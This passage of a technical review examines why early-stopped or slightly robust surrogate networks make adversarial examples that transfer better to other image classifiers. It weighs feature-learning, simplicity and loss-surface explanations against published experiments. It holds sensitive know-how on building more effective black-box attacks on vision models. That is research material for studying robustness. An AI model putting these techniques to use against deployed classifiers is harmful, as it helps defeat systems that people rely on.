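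Benz and colleagues also tested for shared features without using an attack. They rebuilt images from a source network, using the matching procedure behind $D_R$ and $D_{NR}$, and had other networks classify the results. The networks were versions of VGG16 that differed only in their normalization. The version with BN recognized 75.3% of the images rebuilt from the version without normalization, which recognized only 45.6% of the images rebuilt from the BN version. With adversarially trained networks, the rates were 81.3% and 85.0%, so the features of robust networks carried over well in both directions. This supports the claim that robust features are more widely shared, and it doesn't depend on how smooth the surrogate's loss is around the test images.

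None of these comparisons involves checkpoints. Benz and colleagues published transfer curves by epoch only for ResNet-18 surrogates, all with BN, so their results do not show whether removing BN shifts or shrinks the early-stopping peak. Plotting the same curves for a surrogate without BN would be a useful test of their account. A network without BN learns fewer non-robust features late in training, so its transferability should decline less after the peak. If it declined just as much, something other than non-robust features would have to be causing the decline.

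### Other signs that robustness comes early

Before Benz and colleagues looked for a turning point in training, Wang and Horne (2020) reported in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* a stage at which networks start to rely heavily on non-robust features to raise their accuracy on normal images. They also found that mixing images with mostly robust features into each training batch made networks less vulnerable to PGD-style attacks.

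Related research divides images into low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies, which are fine detail. Benz and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, and note that researchers widely regard non-robust features as high-frequency. If that is right, learning robust features first may be one form of networks' general tendency to learn simple functions first, and the feature and simplicity explanations would overlap.

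The most recent evidence concerns natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, rather than adversarial perturbations. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a network represents clean and corrupted copies of the same image at successive epochs. In the layers nearest the input, the two representations were most alike early in training and then drifted apart, which did not happen in the deeper layers.

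They then tested whether keeping the early state of these shallow layers helped. Freezing the shallow layers of a ResNet-50 early in its ImageNet training, while the other layers continued to train, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the shallow layers to an earlier checkpoint partway through training, and then updating them only slowly, gave 43.1%.

Because this is an intervention rather than a correlation, it shows that ordinary training gives up some early robustness. It does not show that the lost robustness is the kind that matters for transfer. Benz and colleagues found that networks without normalization were more robust to noise but less robust to fog and low contrast, so a network can gain one kind of robustness while losing another. Freezing a surrogate's shallow layers early and measuring transfer at the end of training would test whether preserving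 early robustness improves transfer.

### A theorem in which non-robust features win

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training makes a network learn mainly non-robust features. Their result concerns an idealized kind of image made of $P$ patches. Each class $y$ has one robust feature $u_y$ and one non-robust feature $v_y$, all at right angles to one another, and every patch contains one of the two plus random noise $\xi_p$:

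$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad \text{(robust patch)}, \qquad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p \quad \text{(non-robust patch)}$$

They make two main assumptions. Robust features are much stronger where they occur, so every $\alpha_p$ is far larger than every $\beta_p$. Non-robust features are much more common, so common that they dominate even when large coefficients count extra:

$$\sum_{\text{robust}} \alpha_p^{\tau} \ll \sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta_p^{\tau}, \qquad \tau \geq 3$$

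Their example is a photograph of a cat in which a few patches show the ears, while most contain faint texture that looks like noise to a person. The perturbation budget is about the size of $\beta_p$, enough to replace the texture but not to remove the ears.

The network has two layers and learns by gradient descent with a small learning rate. For small inputs, its activation function is proportional to the cube of the input, and this is why the sums matter. Let $w$ be the weights of one filter for class $y$. Ignoring the noise, a rough calculation gives the speed at which the filter picks up each feature early in training:

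$$\text{speed along } u_y \propto \langle w, u_y \rangle^2 \sum_{\text{robust}} \alpha_p^3, \qquad \text{speed along } v_y \propto \langle w, v_y \rangle^2 \sum_{\text{non-robust}} \beta_p^3$$

The filter starts with random weights, so it doesn't systematically favor either feature at first. Suppose an image has 2 robust patches with $\alpha_p = 3$ and 500 non-robust patches with $\beta_p = 1$. The sums of the cubed strengths are 54 and 500, so the filter moves towards the non-robust feature about nine times as fast, although each robust patch is three times as strong.

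The theorem is consistent with Benz and colleagues' account of where ordinary training ends up, but the calculation does not reproduce their order of learning. In this model, the non-robust features lead from the start. With only 10 non-robust patches in the example, the sums would be 54 and 10, and the robust feature would lead. Which kind a network learns first depends on how strong and how common each kind is in the data, and the theorem's assumptions determine the answer. The network in the proof also has no BN layers, so non-robust features can dominate without normalization, at least in this simplified setting.

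## The loss-surface explanation: flatter regions after the learning rate drops

Growing complexity and the order of feature learning don't readily explain why transfer jumps within a few epochs of a learning-rate drop. Gubri and colleagues explain the jump using the loss surface, which is the training loss pictured as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height. They argue that after the drop, the weights move into a fairly flat region, where the network is at its best as a surrogate, and then slowly move into a sharper one.

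### Two ways to measure sharpness

Sharpness is the largest rise in the training loss $L$ within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the weights $w$:

$$\mathrm{Sharpness}_\rho(w) = \max_{\lVert v \rVert_2 \leq \rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

Here $v$ is any change to the weights of length at most $\rho$. Searching millions of directions for the worst $v$ is difficult, so researchers usually measure curvature instead. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each weight moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, and for a small $v$ the loss is approximately

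$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

The largest eigenvalue of $H$, written $\lambda_{max}$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace of $H$ is the sum of all its eigenvalues, so it adds up the curvature over every direction. For a network with $p$ weights, the two numbers give the worst rise in the ball and the average rise for a random step of length $\rho$:

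$$\text{worst rise} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \lambda_{max}, \qquad \text{average rise} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \, \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{p}$$

Suppose a network has two weights, with a curvature of 15 along one and 1 along the other. The largest eigenvalue is 15 and the trace is 16. For $\rho = 0.1$, the worst rise is 0.075 and the average rise is 0.04. If both curvatures were 8, the trace and the average rise would be the same, but the worst rise would fall to 0.04. It is therefore useful to have both measures.

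An ImageNet ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its full Hessian would have about 650 trillion entries. Software can compute the product of the Hessian and a chosen vector without building the matrix, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Gubri and colleagues estimated both measures after every epoch of their CIFAR-10 run, using 1,000 random training images.

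### A valley with one weight

A loss with a single weight shows why a lower learning rate changes the way training moves. Let the loss be $L(w) = \frac{15}{2}w^2$, a valley with its floor at $w = 0$ and a curvature of 15 everywhere. The slope at $w$ is $15w$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot 15w = (1 - 15\eta)\,w$$

A learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by −0.5 at each step, so the weight jumps across the minimum to the opposite side. A rate of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.85, so the weight moves down one side without crossing the minimum.

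| Step | Weight, rate 0.1 | Loss, rate 0.1 | Weight, rate 0.01 | Loss, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.50 | 1 | 7.50 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.88 | 0.85 | 5.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 2.83 |

The high rate reaches the floor sooner here because the example leaves out the error in each batch's gradient. That error moves the weight further when the rate is high. If the error has variance $s^2$, the weight never settles, and its average loss levels off at about $0.1 s^2$ with the high rate and $0.0027 s^2$ with the low one. Dividing the rate by 10 therefore lets the weight get much closer to the floor, with an average loss 37 times lower.

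This matches the first two stages that Gubri and colleagues describe. Before the learning rate drops, the weights bounce between the walls high up in a valley of the loss surface, and transferability levels off. After the drop, the weights move down into the valley, and the network reaches its best performance as a surrogate within a few epochs.

In the third stage, the loss keeps falling while sharpness slowly rises, and the weights settle into what the paper calls a "deep hole". The same formula suggests why this happens only at a low learning rate. In a narrower valley with a curvature of 50, a rate of 0.1 would multiply the weight by −4 at each step and drive it out of the valley, while a rate of 0.01 would multiply it by 0.5 and let it settle. Plain gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a rate of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01. The real runs used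 momentum of 0.9, which nearly doubles both limits but keeps them tenfold apart.

Gubri and colleagues describe the stages in words and a sketch but don't include this calculation, and a network with millions of weights may not behave like a parabola. Still, the calculation makes their account more plausible because it offers a reason why training can't settle in the narrow minima until the learning rate falls.

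### Sharpness from epoch to epoch

The main evidence comes from training on CIFAR-10 with the standard schedule. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both fell abruptly right after each learning-rate drop, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly as training continued and transfer declined. The curves are averages over three training runs. Because the two measures agree, it is unlikely that one unusual direction in weight space produced the pattern.

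This explanation covers more of the timing than its rivals do. It explains the sudden rise and why the peak moves with the learning rate drop. It also explains why transfer does not decline at a constant rate of 0.1, since the narrow minima are out of reach at that rate, and why transfer recovers under cyclic rates, since a higher rate would throw the weights out of a narrow minimum.

However, the parabola can't reproduce the fall in sharpness. Its curvature is 15 everywhere, so moving towards its minimum lowers the loss but doesn't change the sharpness. The real surface must be less curved where the weights move after the learning rate drops than where they were before.

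Both Hessian measures may fall after the learning-rate drop because the network has reached a wider stretch of valley, but its growing confidence could also explain the fall. For a two-class network that gives the true class a probability $q$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 when $q$ is 0.6, 0.09 when it is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Curvature with respect to the weights depends partly on this factor. A learning-rate drop quickly makes the network more confident about its training images, which could lower both measures even if the valley were no wider.

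Confidence is unlikely to explain the later rise in sharpness, because a network usually becomes even more confident on its training images towards the end of training, which should reduce curvature. The slow rise is therefore better evidence that the network moved into a narrower region than the sudden fall is that it moved into a wider one.

The timing also doesn't establish what causes the jump in transfer, because loss, accuracy, gradient alignment and sharpness all change when the learning rate drops, and any of them could be responsible. Surrogates trained specifically to be flat provide a more direct test of the loss-surface explanation.

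### Measuring the crossing: the alpha quantity

Gubri and colleagues also checked whether the weights really do cross the valley before the drop. They used a measure from Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021), in *Cockpit*, a tool for monitoring the training of neural networks. The measure, $\alpha$, indicates where each step lands relative to the lowest point along its own direction:

1. Record the loss and the slope along the direction of the step, both before and after the step.
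2. Estimate how noisy these four numbers are from the individual images in each batch.
3. Fit a parabola to them, taking the noise into account.
4. Rescale it so that the starting point is −1, the floor is 0 and the point at equal height on the opposite wall is +1.

The step stopped short of the floor if $\alpha$ is negative and overshot it if $\alpha$ is positive. In the parabola with curvature 15, $\alpha = 15\eta - 1$. The high rate gives 0.5, halfway up the other side, and the low rate gives −0.85, a small step down from the start.

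Gubri and colleagues computed $\alpha$ at every fourth step over epochs 50 to 54, the five best for transfer, and over epochs 45 to 49, just before the learning rate dropped. The average was higher before the drop, with a p-value below $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ in a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variance. A similar comparison around the drop at epoch 100 gave a p-value of 0.0044. Because they ran two tests and wanted a combined significance level of 1%, they required each p-value to be below 0.005, which the second result only narrowly met.

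The p-values are probably too small. The test treats the values of $\alpha$ as independent, but steps taken close together start from similar weights and, with momentum, point in similar directions. The gap at the first drop is clear enough that this hardly matters, but the result at the second drop could well fail a test that accounts for this dependence.

Schneider and colleagues also explain that their tool does not support batch normalization layers, because the gradient for a single image is not well defined when a layer mixes information across the batch. The surrogate is a ResNet-50, which normally has these layers, but the description of the test does not mention the problem. The loss and slope of a whole batch are still well defined, so the problem affects only the noise estimates used in the fit.

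Even a perfect version of the test would provide little evidence about transfer. If curvature stays the same, dividing the learning rate by 10 must lower $\alpha$, as the formula for the parabola shows. A lower average would therefore confirm that steps overshoot less after the drop, but that is the expected result. The test also compares only averages, so it does not show that a typical step crosses the whole valley before the drop or lands on the floor afterwards.

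Schneider and colleagues found that all the good runs across several training problems had a median $\alpha$ above zero, which indicates overshooting, so overshooting is not a fault in itself. They suggest that it speeds up early progress but eventually keeps training from converging. The crossing stage may therefore help prepare for the descent, which would fit the smaller transfer peak when the learning rate dropped as early as epoch 25.

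### Why a flat region should help transfer

Sharpness measures how much the loss changes when the surrogate's weights change, but a transfer attack changes the image and then uses it on a different network. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) proposed the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis in *LGV* to connect sharpness to transfer.

The hypothesis adapts an older argument about accuracy on new images. If the loss on new images is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, weights at a wide minimum of the training loss will still have a low loss on new images, while weights at a narrow minimum may not. The same reasoning can be applied to attacks, which maximize the loss. If the target's loss, as a function of the image, is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, an adversarial example on a wide peak of the surrogate's loss will still have a high loss on the target, while one on a narrow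 peak may miss the target's peak.

Take a peak of height 4 and curvature $c$, and let the target's peak lie a distance $d$ from the surrogate's. An attack that reaches the top on the surrogate gives the target a loss of

$$J_{target} = 4 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,d^2$$

| Shift $d$ | Wide peak, $c = 2$ | Narrow peak, $c = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

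Suppose the target mislabels an image whenever the target's loss on it is above 1. Both examples then succeed at a shift of 0.1, but only the one from the wide peak succeeds at 0.5, even though the surrogate's loss is 4 in every case.

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions:

- The two losses have a similar shape and differ mainly by a shift. The *LGV* paper considers this most reasonable when the networks share an architecture or belong to the same family.
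- A surrogate that is flat with respect to its weights also has wide peaks with respect to the image.
- The surrogate still has useful gradients. A completely flat loss would tolerate any shift but would give the attack no direction to follow.

The loss-surface hypothesis predicts that, other things being equal, a flatter surrogate will transfer better. It doesn't clearly predict which targets should benefit most. A more distant architecture probably means a larger shift between the surrogate's loss and the target's, which makes a wide peak more useful, but beyond some point the target's loss no longer resembles a shifted copy of the surrogate's. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with both the CIFAR-10 gains, which were largest for dissimilar targets, and the ImageNet gains, which were largest for the surrogate's own architecture, so neither result tests it strongly.

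### Evidence for the misalignment hypothesis

*LGV* starts with a fully trained ImageNet ResNet-50 and trains it for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the original starting rate. This rate is high enough to push the weights out of their minimum, and 40 copies of the network are saved during the extra training. Averaging the copies' weights gives one network near the centre of the region they cover, just as averaging the positions of a weight bouncing between two valley walls gives a point near the valley floor.

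Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness on 10,000 training images and attacked with BIM at the usual budget of 4/255. The last three columns give success rates against separate targets.

| Surrogate | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 558 | 16,258 | 45.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| One high-rate copy | 168 | 4,295 | Usually lower | Usually lower | Usually lower |
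| Average of the copies | 30 | 1,837 | 84.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |

The averaged network is by far the flattest of the three and the best surrogate, even though its test accuracy is only 72.2%, compared with 76.1% for the fully trained network. Moving the weights a distance of 100 in random directions raised the averaged network's training loss by about 0.4 and the fully trained network's by about 6.7.

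One experiment tested for wide peaks and a shift between the surrogate and target losses by plotting the loss over a plane in image space for each image. The plane contained the original image and two adversarial examples, one from the fully trained network and one from the ensemble of high-rate copies. Averaged over 500 images, the fully trained network's loss had a narrow, very steep peak, while the copies' loss had a broad one. The ResNet-50 target's contours had a similar general shape to the copies' but were shifted.

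These pictures are the most direct support for the hypothesis, though the choice of slice favors it somewhat. Each slice passes through the surrogate's adversarial examples, where the surrogate's loss is bound to be high. Any other network's loss would probably peak elsewhere, so some shift should appear even if the two losses are not copies of each other. The similar shape of the contours is therefore stronger evidence than the shift.

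Lower sharpness alone does not make a network a better surrogate. Each single copy is much flatter than the fully trained network, yet usually a worse surrogate, and Gubri and colleagues conclude that other factors also matter. Position in the valley may be one of them. In the valley picture, a single copy saved at a high learning rate is still bouncing between the walls, much like a checkpoint from before the drop. A good surrogate may need to be near the floor of a wide valley, where both loss and sharpness are low.

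Gubri (2023), in the doctoral thesis *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, which covers both lines of work, cautiously offers the hypothesis as a reason why flatness "could" increase transferability. Applying it to early stopping requires a further inference, because the *LGV* experiments start from a finished network and do not track the peaks of its loss across training epochs.

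Miller and Vosoughi's curvature measurements partly fill that gap. They found lower curvature at the best epoch, which the hypothesis would predict if the early checkpoint has wider peaks. The simplicity explanation also predicts lower curvature, so the two explanations differ mainly in whether they attribute the change to the complexity of what the network has learned or to the region where its weights have settled.

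## Does the order of feature learning explain the peak?

Unlike the simplicity and loss-surface explanations, the feature explanation distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones, so it makes predictions that the other two do not. If a network learns mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, a surrogate with only non-robust features should keep improving as it trains. An ordinary surrogate should also keep getting better at fooling targets that use only non-robust features. Gubri and colleagues looked for both trends on CIFAR-10 and found neither.

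### Surrogates trained on altered images

They trained one ResNet-50 on $D_R$, the altered training set with mainly robust features, and another on $D_{NR}$, the set made with an ordinary network. They used every checkpoint to attack the ten ordinary targets, always starting from the same unaltered test images, and averaged the results over three training runs.

The success curves of the $D_R$ and $D_{NR}$ surrogates both had the same shape as the ordinary surrogate's. For each of the ten targets, success peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and fell after each peak. Gubri and colleagues had expected the two curves to cross if the feature explanation were right, with the $D_R$ surrogate getting worse after the early peak and the $D_{NR}$ surrogate getting better.

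The $D_{NR}$ result is weaker evidence than the dataset's name suggests. Benz and colleagues point out that $D_{NR}$ also contains robust features, in whatever mixture an ordinary network uses. A surrogate trained on it could therefore learn the robust features first and the others later, as ordinary surrogates are thought to do. In that case, the feature explanation would predict the observed curve.

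The $D_R$ result is harder to reconcile with the feature explanation, though for a different reason from the one Gubri and colleagues give. If the explanation is right, the success of a surrogate trained on $D_R$ should level off after the peak, because the surrogate has few non-robust features to learn late in training. Gubri and colleagues instead take the explanation to predict a falling curve. The surrogate's success did fall, which suggests that something other than newly learned non-robust features made it a worse surrogate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because networks trained on $D_R$ keep only part of their accuracy under attack and so must still use some non-robust features.

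A more direct test of the prediction would train the surrogate on $D_{rand}$ or $D_{det}$, where only non-robust features help the network predict the correct class. Gubri and colleagues left both out of this experiment because training on them was unstable. Even on $D_{NR}$, they had to halve the initial learning rate to 0.05.

### Targets trained on altered images

To test the other prediction, they trained four ResNet-50 targets, one on each altered dataset, and attacked them from every checkpoint of an ordinary surrogate. Some of these targets are far easier to fool than others, so the perturbation budget was 16/255 against the $D_R$ target, 2/255 against the $D_{NR}$ target and 1/255 against the other two. Because the budgets differ, we can compare the timing of the curves across targets but not their heights.

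The same epoch of the surrogate was best against all four targets. According to the feature explanation, the early checkpoint should have been best against the $D_R$ target, and the fully trained network best against the targets with only non-robust features.

This is stronger evidence than the experiment with altered surrogates because it includes $D_{rand}$ and $D_{det}$. To fool a network that relies on non-robust features, an attack has to disturb those features. So the early checkpoint must already have learned some of the non-robust features these targets use, and its gradients must have exposed them better than the final network's did.

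In the original experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, however, a network trained on $D_{det}$ classified fewer than half of normal test images correctly. Many images probably lie so close to such a target's decision boundary that almost any change would push them across it. Testing random changes of 1/255 would show how many successes come from this general fragility. Such fragility would raise the whole curve, but would not obviously produce a peak at the same epoch as for the other targets.

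### What a shared decline can rule out

Gubri and colleagues "tend to refute" the feature explanation in the abstract and more firmly "reject" it at the end. They use transferability as a stand-in for how similar the features computed by two networks are. Since the early checkpoint transfers better to both kinds of target, they conclude that it is more similar to both and that training involves no trade-off between robust and non-robust features.

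But success also depends on how well the attack works on the surrogate. If the higher curvature of the fully trained surrogate's loss makes attacks on it less effective, transfer will fall against every target, whatever features the surrogate has learned. This general decline could hide a shift from robust to non-robust features.

Suppose that success against a target is proportional to attack quality times the share of the surrogate's features that the target also uses. In this made-up example, the robust share falls from 60% to 40% late in training, and attack quality halves.

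| | Early checkpoint | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Attack quality | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Robust share | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Non-robust share | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score against a robust-feature target | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score against a non-robust-feature target | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Both scores fall even though the surrogate has shifted towards non-robust features. The shift is visible only in the size of the declines, two thirds for one target and a quarter for the other. Such a difference would be hard to see in the actual experiment, because the budgets ranged from 1/255 to 16/255 and the same loss of attack quality may matter more at one budget than at another.

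Even in this example, the shift doesn't cause the decline against the non-robust-feature target, because on its own it would have made the fully trained surrogate better against that target. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a changing balance of features is not the main cause of the peak. They are weaker evidence that the balance doesn't change at all, and Benz and colleagues' images with conflicting labels suggest that it can.

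### A reply: only the most fragile features come late

Zhang and colleagues' phrase "very non-robust features" suggests the reply that networks learn mildly non-robust features early and the most fragile ones late. An early checkpoint would then be a good surrogate even against a $D_{rand}$ target. The features learned later would differ more between networks, so an attack made on a later checkpoint would rely less on the shared ones.

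The reply fits the results with altered targets. It also fits the $D_{NR}$ curve, since a surrogate trained on that set could learn mildly fragile features first and more fragile ones later. It fits the $D_R$ curve only if enough very fragile features remain in that dataset to make the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer less well.

However, accepting the reply means giving up much of the original explanation, because transfer now depends on whether other networks share a feature rather than on whether the feature is robust. Fragility also has to be measured independently of transfer, or "very non-robust" will just mean "transfers badly". One could measure it by calculating how useful a feature remains at several small perturbation budgets, using the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

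Learning features in order of fragility also does not explain why a surrogate improves sharply after the learning-rate drop, at epoch 51 of one run and epoch 126 of another.

### How the learning rate could control the order

Research on ordinary accuracy offers a possible link. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, asked why networks that start with a high learning rate end up more accurate than networks that start with a low one. In their CIFAR-10 example, a network started at 0.01 was more accurate than one started at 0.1 until the first learning-rate drop at epoch 60, and then fell behind.

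They proved a theorem about a two-layer network trained on data with two types of pattern. One is easy to fit, because a straight boundary separates the classes, but so noisy that the network needs many examples to learn it well. The other has little noise but needs a more complicated boundary. Of the training examples, 20% contain only the easy-to-fit pattern, 20% only the hard-to-fit one, and 60% both.

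With a high learning rate and noisy updates, the network at first learns only the easy-to-fit pattern, from all 80% of the examples that contain it. It learns the hard-to-fit pattern after the rate drops. With a low rate from the start, it quickly learns the hard-to-fit pattern, which is enough to classify the 60% of examples that contain both. It then learns the easy-to-fit pattern less well, because it learns from only the 20% of examples that contain that pattern alone.

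Li and colleagues also added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images that a network could memorize. A network with a low initial learning rate memorized the patch immediately and became less accurate on images without it. A network with a high initial learning rate did not memorize the patch until the rate dropped.

If some fragile features behave like the hard-to-fit pattern, a high learning rate would keep the network from learning them until the rate dropped. This would explain why transfer did not decline when the learning rate stayed at 0.1, and why changing the timing of the drop also changed when transfer peaked. The feature and learning-rate accounts would then describe the same process. This is an inference, because the theorem concerns accuracy on new images, not adversarial examples.

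The inference has a gap, because hard to fit does not mean non-robust. In the theorem's data, the hard-to-fit part of an input is

$$x_2 = \alpha z \ \text{ if } y = +1, \qquad x_2 = \alpha\,(z \pm \zeta) \ \text{ if } y = -1$$

where $z$ has length 1, $\zeta$ has a much smaller length $r$, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The positive class lies between two groups of negative examples, so no straight boundary can separate them. A change of length $\alpha r$ is enough to turn a positive pattern into a negative one, so the pattern is indeed fragile. But the easy-to-fit pattern is fragile too. In $d$ dimensions, its guaranteed distance from the boundary is only $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. Which pattern is easier to reverse depends on $r$ and $d$.

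The patterns learned after the drop are also easy to generalize, so other networks would probably learn them too. That could help explain why transfer rises after the drop. Explaining the later decline would still require another group of patterns that are learned more slowly and shared less widely, and the theorem has no such group.

Training a surrogate at a learning rate of 0.01 from the start would test the combined account. If the account is right, the surrogate should learn hard-to-fit patterns early and other patterns less well, so it should never be as good as the best checkpoint of an ordinary run. Miller and Vosoughi's run started at that rate, but the timing of its peak doesn't show whether the peak was lower than usual.

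### Slightly robust surrogates

The feature explanation also assumes that robust features transfer better. Research on adversarially trained surrogates is relevant to this assumption, although it compares fully trained networks, not checkpoints.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ImageNet ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. The L2 norm of the training perturbations ranged from 0, which is ordinary training, to 5. The main attacks were targeted and had a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for the paper's best-performing loss function.

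| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at length 0.1 | Trained at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.07 levels out of 255. Yet training the surrogate on perturbations of this length nearly doubled the attack's success against VGG16. Every convolutional target was easiest to fool from a surrogate trained at about this length, and success fell as the surrogate became more robust than that.

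Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so attacks on it don't change those features. To check, they altered one image until the surrogate represented it like another, then measured how similar the target's representations of the two images were. With VGG16 as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for the one trained at length 0.1, and 0.33 for the one trained at length 5.

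These results favor the version of the feature explanation in which fragility is a matter of degree. The best surrogate for ordinary convolutional targets seems to lack the most fragile features but keep the moderately fragile ones. If greater robustness always helped, the surrogate trained at length 5 should have been the best.

An early checkpoint and a slightly robust network may still be good surrogates for different reasons. Gubri and colleagues tested both with untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 surrogates at 4/255. On ImageNet, slight adversarial training gave an average success rate of 49.7%, compared with 20.0% for early stopping. On CIFAR-10, early stopping did better, with 70.2% compared with 62.5%. A reversal this clear would be surprising if both methods worked by removing the same fragile features. However, the adversarial training used different perturbations on the two datasets,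 which may explain part of the reversal. Adversarial training also makes networks flatter, so its success is not evidence for the feature explanation alone.

### Strongly robust surrogates

Three later studies seem to disagree about more robust surrogates. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) took 68 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks built to resist attacks. They ordered the models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong direct attacks, and picked one at random from each tenth of the list. They used these ten as surrogates against the other defended models.

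Fenaux and colleagues found that, for nine transfer attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and attack success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, though, even a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship. It also provides little evidence about early checkpoints, because every surrogate and target was a defended model.

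Their comparison of defended and undefended surrogates is more informative. Attacks transferred best when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. On average over the nine attacks, undefended CIFAR-10 targets misclassified 77.4% of images crafted on undefended surrogates, but only 20.7% to 28.2% of those crafted on defended ones. The difference was smaller for defended targets, which misclassified 19.4% to 21.3% of images crafted on defended surrogates and 14.8% of those crafted on undefended ones.

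LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before attacking, was an exception. Undefended targets misclassified 91.9% and 95.5% of the images it made with two of the three defended surrogates, while no other attack exceeded 33% with either. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes the surrogate less robust. If so, the surrogate may regain the non-robust features that ordinary targets use. But LGV also benefits from attacking many copies of the network.

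*Defense That Attacks* reports the opposite for ordinary targets. It tested attacks from four surrogate architectures, each trained both ordinarily and adversarially, on eight larger ImageNet architectures. Ordinary targets classified 32.9% of images correctly under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 26.6% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. The accuracy of adversarially trained targets fell much further, from 48.1% to 13.2%.

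The 6.3-point advantage against ordinary targets may not come entirely from robust features. The ordinary surrogates were ready-made networks, while the adversarially trained convolutional ones stopped training early, based on their loss on clean validation images. For these convolutional surrogates, the comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of early stopping.

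*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, shows how much the perturbation budget matters. At 4/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. Transfer among four robust classifiers averaged 5.8%, which is less small when compared with a direct attack on the robust ResNet-50, which succeeded only 32.2% of the time. At 16/255, however, examples from a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time.

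### Why the studies disagree

Comparing the attack's budget with the perturbations the surrogate learned to resist resolves much of the disagreement. RobustBench ranks models at perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which roughly indicates what its models can resist. The table covers only attacks on ordinary targets.

| Study | Surrogate's resistance | Attack budget | Robust surrogates against ordinary targets |
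|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Length 0.1 | 16/255, a length of up to 24 | Much better than ordinary ones |
| *Defense That Attacks* | 2/255 | 16/255 | Somewhat better |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | About 4/255 | 16/255 | Strong, 78.5% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | About 4/255 | 4/255 | Weak, 5.6% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | About 8/255 | 8/255 | Much worse |

Robust surrogates worked well when the attack's budget was several times the one they were trained to resist, and badly when the two budgets were about equal. This follows from the definition of a robust feature, since a surrogate that uses only features robust to the attack's budget leaves the attack little to exploit. With a larger budget, the attack can reverse features that many networks share. The pattern is an inference across experiments that used different attacks and networks, and the results also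 depend on which surrogate is paired with which target.

A large budget also makes success harder to interpret. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed by damaging the image so much that many networks fail, even if they share no particular weakness. This objection applies less to the targeted attacks of Springer and colleagues, because general damage rarely makes a network predict the attacker's chosen label.

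Early checkpoints show a similar dependence on the budget. On CIFAR-10, their advantage was much larger at 4/255 than at 2/255, which is expected if they relied on features that a very small perturbation cannot reverse. But a smoother loss around the image would also help more when the perturbation is larger. And the early checkpoint was still the best surrogate against the $D_{rand}$ and $D_{det}$ targets at 1/255, where robust features should have helped little.

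### An experiment that could settle the question

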